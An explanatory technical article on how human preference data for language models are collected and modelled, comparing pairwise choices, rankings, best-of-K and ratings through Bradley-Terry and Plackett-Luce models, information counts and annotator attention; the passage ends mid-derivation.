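# Pairwise comparisons, rankings and multiple samples in human preference data for language models

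## How human preferences are collected and turned into training data

Human preference data are records of people's judgements about texts that language models have written. Usually, a person reads two responses to one prompt and marks the better one. Companies use these records to train chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and to compare finished models. People could instead put five responses in order, pick the best of four, or give each one a mark out of seven, and each task would produce a different kind of record.

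Developers use human preferences late in a model's training. They first train the model to predict the next word over a very large body of text. At this stage the model continues text instead of answering it, so given a question about the capital of France, it may continue with the same question about Germany and Italy (an example from Lambert's 2026 textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Developers then fine-tune the model on worked examples of instructions and answers, which mostly teaches it the form of a reply. In mathematics and programming, they can then reward answers that a program has checked. Preferences cover what no program can check, such as which poem is better or which explanation is clearer. Asking people to judge answers is practical because telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one, as Lambert explains in *Lecture 8* of the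 course that accompanies the book.

### One prompt, from response to reward

Suppose the prompt is "Why is the sky blue? Explain it to a ten-year-old." The model picks each word partly at random, so the same prompt yields a different text each time. Four runs might give these:

- Response A is short, correct and pitched at a child.
- Response B is correct but leans on the phrase "Rayleigh scattering" without explaining it.
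- Response C is friendly and vague, and hardly explains anything.
- Response D claims that the sky reflects the sea, which is false.

In a pairwise comparison, an annotator reads two model responses and picks the one they prefer. Annotators are usually paid contractors who work from pages of instructions. A large project collects tens of thousands of these comparisons.

The next step is to fit a reward model, which gives any response to any prompt a numerical score. Engineers usually start from a copy of the language model and replace its last layer, the one that predicts the next word, with a layer that outputs a single number. They then need a rule that connects scores to choices, and nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It makes the chance of preferring A to B a logistic function of the difference between their scores:

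$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the gap is 1 and the formula gives A a 73% chance of being preferred. A gap of 2 gives 88%, and equal scores give 50%. Only the gap matters, so scores of 102 and 101 also give 73%. The zero point is therefore arbitrary. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) set it so that the human-written summaries in their dataset scored 0 on average.

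Fitting adjusts the reward model so that it assigns high probability to the choices annotators made. The loss for one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's choice. If the model scores A 1 point higher than B, the loss is 0.31 if the annotator picked A and 1.31 if the annotator picked B. Each comparison records which response the annotator preferred but not by how much, so the model's information about the size of preferences has to come from the pattern of choices over many comparisons, together with the logistic assumption.

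The last step is reinforcement learning, which gives the whole procedure its name, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The language model writes responses to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, in the early work Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), changes the language model so that high-scoring responses become more probable. No person takes part in this loop. The quantity that the algorithm maximises also contains a penalty:

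$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $\pi$ the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ a frozen copy from before this step, and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. Stiennon and colleagues used the penalty to keep the model from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and to keep its responses similar to those used to train the reward model. Developers can then collect new comparisons of the improved model's responses and repeat the process.

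A popular shortcut, direct preference optimization (DPO), does without the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the fact that the penalised objective has an exact solution: the best model multiplies each response's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Turned around, the same equation expresses the score through the model itself:

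$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The term $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, so it depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so the term cancels, and the loss described above can train the language model directly. DPO changes how the model is fitted but still uses pairs of chosen and rejected responses. Rafailov and colleagues pointed out that the derivation also works for full rankings under the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to rankings.

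### Six ways to judge the same four responses

Suppose the annotator thinks A is best, then B, then C, with D last. What goes on record depends on the task.

| Format | What the annotator does | What goes on record |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | Picks the better of two responses | A over B |
| Graded comparison | Picks the better of two and marks by how much | A over B, "slightly better" |
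| Best-of-K choice | Picks the single best of K responses | A is best of the four; B, C and D stay unordered |
| Best-worst choice | Picks the best and the worst of K | A is best, D is worst; B and C stay unordered |
| Ranking of K | Puts K responses in order, with K at least 3 | A, B, C, D |
| Rating | Gives each response its own mark on a fixed scale | A 6, B 5, C 3, D 1 (out of 7) |

Rating is the only format in the table that judges each response by itself. The others record only how responses compare, so the record would look the same if all four responses were excellent or all four were useless. Lambert makes this point about training pairs, where the chosen answer need not be correct, only better than the other one. Ratings can be the richest format, because they give both the order of the responses and the distances between them, but only if an annotator's 5 means the same thing from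 one day to the next.

Best-of-K choice is easily confused with best-of-n sampling. Best-of-K choice is a human judgement, whereas best-of-n sampling means drawing n responses, scoring them with a reward model and keeping the top one. Stiennon and colleagues did this with n as high as 512. The word "ranking" can also cause confusion. Lambert's book contrasts "rankings" with "ratings" and uses "rankings" for any relative judgement, including a comparison of two responses. In Lambert's lecture, the example of a ranking is an annotator who prefers B to A, and the "pairwise rankings" that almost everyone is said to train on are pairwise comparisons. Below, "ranking" refers only to rankings of at least three responses.

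### From best-of-four to pairs to rankings

The earliest of OpenAI's papers on training language models this way did not use pairs. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, showed annotators four responses and asked for the best. Their reason was economic: the annotator has to read and understand the prompt anyway, so more options spread that cost. The loss was Bradley-Terry with four terms in the denominator in place of two:

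$$P(\text{A is best}) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}+e^{r_C}+e^{r_D}}$$

"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" (2019) asked people to choose the best of four samples. Earlier experiments had asked them to score samples with absolute numbers, but people found it hard to make fine distinctions consistently, and tests on synthetic tasks suggested that comparisons were almost as useful. About 5,000 best-of-four choices were enough to teach a model a style of writing, such as positive sentiment, while the summarization models were trained on 60,000.

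A year later, the same group had switched to pairwise comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues collected 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. Before seeing a post, annotators wrote down what they took each summary to mean, which revealed ambiguities that a reader of the post would miss. They then marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better, but the loss for the reward model used only which summary they preferred. The team gave most comparisons to just one annotator each because it wanted as many labels as possible.

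OpenAI introduced rankings with InstructGPT, the models described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). About 40 contractors worked on the project. For each prompt, a contractor saw between four and nine responses, rated each from 1 to 7, and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it followed the instruction or gave harmful advice. The contractor then dragged the responses into order from best to worst, and the interface encouraged ties between responses of similar quality. Ranking was again meant to save time, since a ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairs. Four responses yield 6 pairs, and nine yield 36.

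The reward model was also trained on pairs. The team split every ranking into its pairs and fitted a Bradley-Terry model to them, keeping the pairs from one prompt together in training because they are strongly correlated. It dropped the ties and left the ratings from 1 to 7 out of the loss. Annotators had produced grades, ties and marks, but the training step kept only which of two responses had won. Some of the information missing from pairwise data was therefore collected and then discarded, so the history is not a steady move towards richer data. Lambert reports the same of early work at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, where annotators used an eight-point scale but the reward model was trained on a binary choice.

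### What collection looks like now

Outsiders can see little of how large companies currently collect preference data. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model comes with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected them, and many smaller teams use another language model as the judge instead of human annotators. The best public information comes from NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the most recent of these, which has 40,476 items from more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions.

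Each item contains two responses to the same prompt, written by different models. The prompts come from real conversations with chatbots and cover general questions, science, programming and 13 languages other than English. Science annotators needed a relevant degree, and programming annotators needed work experience. They could search the web but not consult a language model. Three to five annotators independently rated each pair on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The scale has no 0, so annotators could not declare a tie, but they could indicate that neither response was valid. They also wrote one or two sentences justifying their judgment.

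Wang and colleagues then reduced these judgements to one number:

1. They discarded the item if any annotator had marked neither response as valid.
2. They kept the three judgements that agreed most closely with each other and dropped the rest.
3. They discarded the item if even those three differed by more than 2 points.
4. They averaged the three and rounded to the nearest whole number.
5. They left items that came out at 0 in the public release, but did not train reward models on them.

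Suppose five annotators answer −2, −2, −1, 1 and 2. The three closest scores, −2, −2 and −1, average −1.67, so the item enters the dataset as −2, "Response 1 is better". The final score doesn't show that two of the five people preferred the other response. If three annotators answer −1, −1 and 1, the average rounds to 0, and the item is excluded from reward-model training as a tie even though two of the three preferred Response 1. These are reasonable ways to get clean labels, and the released data still contain more information than a bare preference pair, but the procedure removes disagreement between annotators.

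The other major source of pairwise judgements is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a public website that opened in 2023. A visitor types a prompt and receives answers from two anonymous models picked by the platform. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for either model, declaring a tie or rejecting both answers as bad (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026). The models' names appear only after the vote. Visitors can also choose the two models themselves, but Arena does not count those votes towards its leaderboard. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper that introduced the method, came with a dataset of 100,000 votes. Constantin's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reported that by June 2026 every major lab was using the leaderboard, and the company behind it was earning money from paid evaluation at a rate of 100 million dollars a year.

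Arena is used to score models, while HelpSteer3-Preference is used to score individual responses. Each Arena vote compares one response from each of two models, and the leaderboard combines many such votes to rank the models. Arena and HelpSteer3-Preference also let people reject both responses, with the options "both are bad" and "neither response is valid" respectively. These options add an absolute judgement that a simple choice between two responses can't express.

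Lambert calls the pairwise comparison "a convention, not a law".

### What "information" means here

Whether the convention is a costly one depends on what it is supposed to preserve. Take a prompt, K responses to it and a fixed amount of annotators' time. The annotators can spend that time on pairwise comparisons, or on rankings, best-of-K choices or judgements of whole groups of responses. What could an analyst learn from the second set of records that the first would not reveal, or would reveal only with more labour? The answer differs for four quantities:

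- **Bits per judgement.** This is information in the engineer's sense. It depends on how many different outcomes a judgement can have and how hard they are to predict in advance.
- **Precision of the scores.** After a given number of judgements, the estimated gap between A and B will still be off by some amount. A format is better in this sense if the typical error is smaller.
- **Disagreement between annotators.** Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B and 60% prefer C to D. Are they the same people? Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it, and some facts about disagreement may not be identifiable from pairs at all, however many one collects.
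- **Strength of preference.** An annotator may think A slightly better than B or vastly better. How strongly one person prefers A is a different matter from how many people prefer it, and Bradley-Terry has a single gap to stand for both.

A format can do well on one criterion and badly on another. For example, ranking four responses allows many more possible outcomes than comparing two, but it still doesn't directly record how strongly the annotator prefers one response to another.

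All four also depend on the person judging. If annotators order the middle of a ranking more or less at random, the extra detail is noise. A ranking can also lose information that pairwise comparisons keep. Someone might prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Three pairwise comparisons can record this cycle, while a ranking forces the annotator to contradict at least one of those preferences.

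## How much information one judgement carries

The quickest way to measure the information in a judgement is to count the answers the annotator could have given. If there were N equally likely answers, the judgement supplies log₂ N bits. One bit is the information in the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. A pairwise comparison without ties has two possible answers, so it supplies at most 1 bit. A ranking of four responses without ties has 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible answers, so it supplies at most 4.58 bits.

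| Task | Responses read | Possible answers | Most bits | Pairs settled | Most bits per response read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pairwise comparison | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 of 1 | 0.50 |
| Two separate pairwise comparisons | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 of 2 | 0.50 |
| Best-of-four choice | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 of 6 | 0.50 |
| Best-worst choice among four | 4 | 12 | 3.58 | 5 of 6 | 0.90 |
| Ranking of four | 4 | 24 | 4.58 | 6 of 6 | 1.15 |

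The best-worst choice comes close to a full ranking of four items because it leaves only one pair undecided. Mohammad and Bravo-Marquez (2017), in *WASSA-2017 Shared Task on Emotion Intensity*, used the format to score tweets for anger, fear, joy and sadness. They point out that picking A as best and D as worst settles five of the six pairs: A beats B, C and D, and both B and C beat D. Deciding whether B beats C takes one more bit, so a full ranking carries 4.58 bits and a best-worst choice carries 3.58.

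If there are no ties, a ranking of four responses settles six pairs but supplies at most 4.6 bits. Six separate yes-or-no answers could come out in 64 combinations, but only 24 of them are consistent with a ranking, and the other 40 contain a cycle. The gap between pairs and bits widens as more responses are ranked, and a ranking of nine settles 36 pairs but supplies at most 18.5 bits.

Reading takes up much of an annotator's time, so the last column of the table matters more than the count itself. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) logged an average of 419 seconds for one choice between two long responses to a deliberately hard question. When annotators also marked the passages they liked and disliked, the time rose to 455 seconds, only 9% more. Seven minutes is a lot to pay for one bit, and extra detail looks cheap once someone has done the reading.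 (Marking up two responses is not the same as putting four in order, which takes more reading as well as more comparing.)

A ranking of four responses should therefore be compared with two separate pairs, which require the same amount of reading. The maximum information from the ranking is 2.3 times that from the two pairs, and the maximum from a best-worst choice is 1.8 times as high. Choosing only the best of four has the same maximum as the two pairs.

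Annotators also have a little less to read when responses share a prompt. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) studied 1,000 chatbot exchanges in which the prompt averaged 84 words and each response about 136. At those lengths, two pairs on different prompts would take 712 words of reading and four responses to one prompt would take 628, a saving of 12%. The saving grows when the prompt is long.

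### Why the count is only a ceiling

If an annotator flips a coin instead of reading, the label has 1 bit of entropy, the standard measure of how unpredictable an outcome is, but it contains no information about the responses. The relevant measure for training is mutual information, which is the entropy of the label minus the entropy that would remain if one already knew which response was better. For the coin flip, that is 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

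Measuring information by the number of possible answers also favours scales with more options. On the six-point scale of HelpSteer3-Preference, a pairwise comparison can carry up to 2.58 bits, more than the 2 bits of a best-of-four choice. A slider from 0 to 100 can carry up to 6.7 bits per response. But Mohammad and Bravo-Marquez note that one annotator may give a text 79 where another gives it 62. Most of those 6.7 bits can therefore be noise.

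How much of a pairwise label is noise? Usually nobody can look up which response is really better, but annotators' agreement gives an estimate. If two annotators are each right with probability $a$, and their errors are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$\text{agreement} = a^2 + (1-a)^2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad a = \frac{1+\sqrt{2\cdot\text{agreement}-1}}{2}$$

If either response is equally likely to be the better one, the information in a label is

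$$I = 1 + a\log_2 a + (1-a)\log_2(1-a)$$

| Agreement between two annotators | Accuracy of each | Bits per label about which response is better |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 59% | 71% | 0.13 |
| 63% | 75% | 0.20 |
| 73% | 84% | 0.36 |
| 90% | 95% | 0.70 |

When annotators agree 73% of the time, each judgement carries about a third of its nominal one bit. The crowd workers recruited by de Langis and colleagues matched the original labels of their dataset 59% of the time, and the dataset's creators had reported 63% agreement with their own annotators. At those rates, five to eight labels carry as much information as one error-free answer.

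The conversion is rough because it assumes that one response really is better and that annotators make mistakes independently. If two annotators believe the same confidently stated falsehood, they will agree, and the formula will treat their agreement as a sign of accuracy. The formula also overestimates accuracy when some pairs are harder than others. Suppose every annotator judges half the pairs correctly and guesses on the other half. They agree 75% of the time, which the formula converts to 85% accuracy and 0.40 bits per label. Their true accuracy is 75%, and a label carries 0.19 bits if the analyst can't tell the easy pairs from the hard ones.

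Noise also reduces the information in rankings. If an annotator correctly identifies the best and worst of four responses but orders the middle two by coin flip, the rankings have 4.58 bits of entropy but carry only 3.58 bits of information, the same as a best-worst choice. If only the top pick is reliable, the information falls to 2 bits, the same as two error-free pairwise comparisons.

The Plackett-Luce model treats a ranking as successive choices of the best remaining response. When the responses are nearly equal, every choice is uncertain, and a choice among $m$ responses carries information in proportion to $1 - 1/m$. This gives 1/2 for a pair, 3/4 for a best-of-four choice, and 3/4 + 2/3 + 1/2, or 1.92, for a full ranking of four. Two pairs, which also involve reading four responses, give 1. The full ranking therefore still carries about 1.9 times as much information as two pairs for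 the same reading, but the best-of-four choice carries less than two pairs.

Ren, Liu and Shroff (2019), in *On Sample Complexity Upper and Lower Bounds for Exact Ranking*, showed that recovering the exact order of a set of items takes as many best-of-m choices as pairwise judgements in the worst case, up to a constant factor. In their proof, the number of wins needed to tell two nearly equal items apart grows with the inverse square of the gap between them, and each choice yields only one winner, however many options are shown. The theorem doesn't cover judgements that rank all the options.

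### Close calls and hidden differences

When annotators split evenly between two responses, Bradley-Terry gives the responses equal scores. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, points out that such a split can arise because the responses are close in quality or because one is much better in a way that is hard to see. In the blue-sky example, an annotator who doesn't know the physics and doesn't stop to check might pick the false response D over the correct response A half the time, although A is much better.

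Xing's model adds two terms to Bradley-Terry:

$$\log\frac{P(A \succ B)}{P(B \succ A)} = \eta + \beta\,(R_A - R_B)$$

Here $R$ is the value the annotator would assign after considering everything relevant, and $\beta$ is an attention multiplier that can vary between comparisons. $\eta$ stands for habits such as favouring the first response or the tidier layout. The formula is ordinary Bradley-Terry when $\eta = 0$ and $\beta = 1$, while the label is unrelated to quality when $\beta = 0$.

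When attention is low and $\eta$ is zero, the information in one label is approximately

$$I \approx \tfrac{1}{8}\,\beta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(R_A - R_B)$$

in nats, which are units of about 1.44 bits. Information therefore grows with the square of attention, and half the attention means a quarter of the information. (At high attention the label approaches its one-bit ceiling and the loss is milder.) Xing also derives how many labels anyone would need to tell which of two responses is better. For a true gap of 1 and an error rate of at most 5%, the formula gives at least 4 labels when $\beta$ is 1, at least 14 when it is 0.5, and at least 325 when it is 0.1.

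A developer can't tell which situation they are in by collecting more labels of the same kind. Even with $\eta$ known, the choice probabilities depend only on the product of attention and gap, so a small gap with high attention and a large gap with low attention can produce the same choice probabilities. In Xing's analysis, total attended information determines how much anyone can learn, even with cleverly chosen questions, and better questions help only if people can discern the answers.

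The model is a simplified account of how people choose, motivated by economic theory in which attention takes effort, and the evidence for it from human subjects is indirect. Xing reanalysed 31,854 choices by 25 people who judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. One choice carried 0.33 bits about the signed difference between the bars, but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the difference. Response time carried 0.035 bits about the size, because people took 2.2 seconds on average over ties and 1.4 seconds over the largest gaps. Some participants' choices were six times as sensitive to the same gap as those of others. Xing cautions that acuity and effort contribute to that spread along with attention. Judging bars is also a very different task from judging essays.

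### Four responses and one reader

If reading more responses makes annotators less attentive, the square rule could cancel a ranking's advantage. Xing analyses only pairs, but under Plackett-Luce the same rule holds for rankings of nearly equal responses. For such responses, a ranking of four carries 1.9 times the information of two pairs at equal attention. If annotators ranking four responses are only 72% as attentive as when comparing a pair, the advantage disappears. At 50%, the ranking carries about half as much information as the two pairs.

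No published experiment seems to have measured that percentage. Xing lists the effect of evaluation time on the information in comparisons as future work. The closest evidence comes from de Langis and colleagues, though their participants never saw more than two responses. They blurred the text on the screen so that 300 participants had to move the mouse over words to read them. Participants spent measurable time on about 55% of the words in the responses, skipping more towards the end and more of the response they rejected. Some of the missing 45% is harmless, since readers barely pause on words like "the". Annotators who agreed with each other also covered about as much of the text as those who disagreed (58% against 57%), so skimming may do less harm than it appears to.

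A second experiment, reported in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (2025), did vary the number of responses. Readers who saw many responses did not report significantly more mental effort than readers who saw one. Engaging fully with several responses has to take more effort than engaging with one, and the paper suggests that participants may not have engaged fully with the extra ones. If so, they gave each response less attention on average, though a questionnaire about effort can't show this.

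In the missing experiment, the same annotators would judge pairs and rank sets of four responses, some with planted errors, while researchers tracked what they read. The drop in how often annotators caught the errors, from pairs to sets of four, would give an estimate of the lost attention.

### Building a ranking out of pairs

A developer can also get a ranking by showing annotators only two responses at a time and choosing each pair based on the earlier answers. With the four responses about the sky, an annotator might prefer A to B and then B to C. C must then rank below A, so nobody needs to compare those two. If the annotator next prefers B to D and then C to D, D ranks last, and four questions have settled the order of all six pairs.

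Binary insertion, the method just used, places each new item by comparing it with the middle of the list, then with the middle of whichever half remains. It never needs more than five questions for four items. No method can guarantee fewer, because a ranking of four items carries 4.58 bits of information and each answer supplies at most one. K items have K! possible orders, so ranking them needs at least log₂ K! questions. That minimum is 19 questions for nine items, which form 36 pairs, and 525 for a hundred items, which form 4,950.

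The number of comparisons needed can fall much further if the items have a simpler structure. *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (2011) treats items as points in a $d$-dimensional space, where their positions determine which rankings are possible. This might be roughly true of responses that differ in only a few qualities. Ranking $n$ items then takes about $d \log n$ well-chosen comparisons, whereas choosing pairs at random requires comparing almost all of the pairs.

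These totals assume error-free answers. At 84% accuracy, an answer carries 0.36 bits, so recovering the order of four responses with near certainty takes at least about 13 answers. Four responses form only six different pairs, so some pairs must be judged more than once, preferably by different people.

Sorting avoids redundant questions, but it reduces reading only if one annotator answers the whole sequence. If five questions go to five annotators, each reads two responses, and the ten readings yield at most 4.58 bits. That is slightly less per reading than the half bit from an ordinary pair.

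Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, used binary insertion in a method for training reward models called LiRE. They compared short clips of simulated robots doing tasks such as pulling a lever or closing a box. A program with access to the true reward labelled the new clip in each comparison "better", "worse" or "equal". If the label was "equal", the new clip joined the same group as the clip it was compared with. A new list was started after 100 comparisons. On average, each comparison yielded 11.3 training pairs but added only 0.47 new clips, whereas a comparison of an independent pair yields one training pair and adds two new clips.

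An answer with three options supplies at most 1.58 bits. The rest of those 11.3 pairs are inferred by transitivity, so one wrong answer can put a clip in the wrong place and corrupt many pairs at once. A list of nearly fifty clips should need five or six questions to place each clip, but ties reduced this to about two. The lists had only about nine levels, and any "equal" ended the search.

Even so, robots trained from the lists did better on most tasks. With 500 questions and the same scoring formula, using lists instead of independent pairs raised the success rate from 70% to 96% at pulling a lever and from 11% to 52% at closing a box, but only from 77% to 79% at turning a dial. On the lever task, lists built with 30% of the answers flipped still led to better results than error-free independent pairs.

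Choi and colleagues attribute the gain to comparing each clip with several others, which lets the reward model learn something about the relative distances between them. Their only test with human answers covered one task and used 200 judgements per method, all from one of the authors. The success rate rose from 43% to 91%. LiRE has two drawbacks for a large annotation project. A crowd can't work on one list in parallel, because each question depends on the previous answer, and the method assumes that preferences are transitive.

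### Choosing which pair to ask about

Strict sorting treats every answer as correct. A method that tolerates errors keeps a running estimate of each item's quality and asks about the pair expected to give the most information. *Monte Carlo Sort for unreliable human comparisons* (2016) models each judgement as correct with a fixed probability and picks the pair whose predicted outcome is closest to 50–50 given the answers so far.

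Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, adapted the Swiss tournament used in chess, in which each round pairs players with similar scores. Their variant, Swiss InfoGain, pairs items to maximise $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the estimated chance that the first item wins. They tested it in simulations without human judges, using 100 items with normally distributed true values and random outcomes that favoured the better item. They measured success by the correlation between estimated and true values.

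- Judging all 4,950 pairs gave a correlation of about 0.96.
- At a budget of around 550 pairs, Swiss InfoGain did better than that, while Bradley-Terry fitted to random pairs did clearly worse.
- Across budgets from 500 to 20,000 pairs, Bradley-Terry with random pairs needed more than 17,500 to overtake Swiss InfoGain.

The size of the saving is unclear because the paper reports that Swiss InfoGain used about 550 pairs in the first experiment but just under 2,500 on average in the second. Even with the larger figure, the saving over random pairs is about sevenfold. The two researchers also tried quicksort, a standard sorting method, but left it out of the results because it performed so poorly.

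The rule has a weakness that this simulation couldn't show. $p(1-p)$ approximates the entropy of the label, not how much the label tells us about quality. The two rise together when every judge is equally attentive, as all the simulated judges were. With people, an estimate near 50–50 may mean that they can't see the difference, and the rule would keep sending them the comparisons where their labels are least informative about quality.

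Experiments with language models have had mixed results. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025) chose pairs using the reward model's uncertainty. They used a small model with 70 million parameters and had another model stand in for the annotator. With 1,400 pairs, their best setting predicted 59.7% of unseen preferences correctly, compared with 56.1% for random pairs. With 3,500 pairs, the figures were 63.5% and 54.9%, but these came from a single run, and the random baseline's drop in accuracy with more data is suspicious.

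*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) matched or beat standard datasets with as little as one-sixth of the annotations. Its two new selection methods favour pairs with a large predicted gap in quality, nearly the opposite of the Swiss rule. The Swiss rule uses close pairs to refine an estimated order, whereas pairs with a wide gap give clear examples for fine-tuning.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compared active selection with random selection in DPO, using current models and equal budgets, and found that random selection was hard to beat. One likely reason is that the candidate pairs came from the model being trained, so even randomly chosen pairs were relevant to what it had to learn.

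## Estimating scores from rankings and from pairs

To train a reward model on rankings, a developer needs a formula for the probability of each ranking, like the one the Bradley-Terry model provides for pairwise choices.

### The Plackett-Luce model on three responses

The usual model for rankings is Plackett-Luce, which treats a ranking as a series of choices of the best remaining response. At each step, the chance of picking a response is proportional to its weight $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the response's score.

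Suppose responses A, B and C about the sky have weights of 4, 2 and 1, which correspond to scores of 1.39, 0.69 and 0. The ranking A, B, C comes about like this:

1. The annotator picks A from all three, with probability 4/7.
2. With A gone, the annotator picks B over C, with probability 2/3.
3. Only C remains, so it takes last place.

Multiplying 4/7 by 2/3 gives 38%. For K responses listed from best to worst, the formula is

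$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \dots \succ y_K) = \prod_{k=1}^{K-1} \frac{e^{r_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{r_j}}$$

The same steps give the chance of every other order:

| Order | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 4/7 × 2/3 | 38.1% |
| B, A, C | 2/7 × 4/5 | 22.9% |
| A, C, B | 4/7 × 1/3 | 19.0% |
| C, A, B | 1/7 × 4/6 | 9.5% |
| B, C, A | 2/7 × 1/5 | 5.7% |
| C, B, A | 1/7 × 2/6 | 4.8% |

A ranks above B in three of these orders, and their probabilities add up to 66.7%. Bradley-Terry gives the same probability, 4/(4+2), that A wins a direct comparison with B. The two probabilities match for any two responses in any Plackett-Luce ranking, so an analyst can fit one set of scores to a mixture of rankings and pairs.

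Plackett-Luce makes the strong assumption that a third response never changes the odds between the other two. If C were a near-copy of A, people who like that kind of answer would split their first places between A and C, and B would lose hardly any. Under Plackett-Luce, however, C takes first places from A and B in proportion to their weights.

### Two ways to fit a ranking

The direct method uses the probability of the whole ranking, called the full likelihood. The loss for A, B, C is then −ln(4/7) − ln(2/3), or 0.97. The alternative, called rank-breaking, splits the ranking into pairs, as InstructGPT's developers did. The Bradley-Terry losses for A over B, A over C and B over C add up to 1.03. Lambert names Starling 7B and 34B as early RLHF models that used a Plackett-Luce loss instead.

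Adding the three losses amounts to multiplying the three probabilities as if the pairs were independent. This gives the ranking A, B, C a probability of 36% instead of 38% and puts 18% of the total probability on the two possible cycles, which no ranking can contain. Splitting rankings into pairs still works because each pair taken by itself follows Bradley-Terry. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, proved that both methods converge to the true scores as the number of rankings grows, if annotators follow Plackett-Luce.

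The proof applies when each ranking is split into all K(K−1)/2 pairs. Selecting pairs by their place in the ranking can bias the scores. For example, an analyst might keep only the best and worst response from each ranking of three. In the table, A is best and C worst in 38.1% of rankings, and the reverse happens in 4.8%. That ratio is 8 to 1, although A's weight is only four times C's, so the estimated gap would be 2.08 instead of 1.39. If the analyst keeps only neighbours in the ranking, the ratio for A and C falls to 2.75 to 1 and the estimated gap is too small, at 1.01.

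### Why split pairs are correlated

If three responses A, B and C are equally good, all six orders are equally likely, and A beats B half the time. Once the analyst knows that A beat B, the chance that A also beat C rises to two thirds, because A is above C in two of the three remaining orders. If B also beat C, A's win over C is certain and adds no information.

Pairs with no response in common are fully independent under Plackett-Luce, a fact that Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) used in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*. A ranking of four therefore contains at least two independent comparisons, A against B and C against D, and a ranking of nine contains at least four. They suspect that this independence is partly an artifact of the model. If half the responses in a set were copies of A and the rest copies of B, then under the model the annotator would choose independently for every pair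 of copies, which no person would do. Real annotators can also misread the prompt, and one such mistake may spoil all 36 pairs from a ranking of nine.

The correlation caused a problem for the InstructGPT team. Lambert recounts that when they shuffled the pairs from all their rankings into one dataset, the reward model overfitted, meaning it learned the training comparisons too closely and did worse on new ones. Each response in a ranking of nine appears in eight pairs, so one pass through the shuffled data could train the model on the same text in eight separate updates.

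They fixed this by treating each prompt as a single batch element, so that one training step uses the average loss over all its pairs. This also takes less compute, because the reward model scores each of the nine responses once, whereas 36 scattered pairs would need 72 scorings. Averaging also makes a ranking of nine count the same as a ranking of four, whereas with a plain sum it would count six times as much.

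### How many independent pairs a ranking is worth

Thirty-six correlated pairs are worth fewer than 36 independent ones, and we can use Fisher information to calculate how many. Fisher information is the variance of the slope of the log-likelihood at the true score, and it measures how sharply a judgement's probability depends on that score. If each judgement carries information $I$, the best possible estimate from $n$ judgements has a variance of about $1/(nI)$. A format with twice the information per judgement therefore needs half as many judgements for the same precision.

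The calculation is simplest for K equally good responses. As the unit, take one pair drawn at random from those K and judged independently.

With the full likelihood, a choice among $m$ equally good responses carries information in proportion to $1 - 1/m$. A full ranking consists of a choice among $K$ responses, then among $K - 1$, and so on down to 2. Their information adds up to $K - H_K$, where $H_K = 1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/K$. A pair carries 1/2, so the ranking is worth $2(K - H_K)$ pairs.

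**Best-of-K choice.** The annotator makes only the first of those choices, so the judgement is worth $2(K-1)/K$ pairs, which is less than 2 for any $K$.

**Splitting.** The evidence about A is now the number of pairs it wins. With four responses and independent pairs, A would have three coin flips, and its number of wins would have a variance of 3/4. In a ranking, A is equally likely to finish in any place and so to win 0, 1, 2 or 3 pairs, which has a variance of 5/4. The signal is the same as for six independent pairs but the noise has 5/3 the variance, so the six pairs are worth 6 ÷ 5/3 = 3.6. For general K the variance grows by a factor of $(K+1)/3$, and the split ranking is worth

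$$\frac{K(K-1)}{2} \div \frac{K+1}{3} = \frac{3K(K-1)}{2(K+1)}$$

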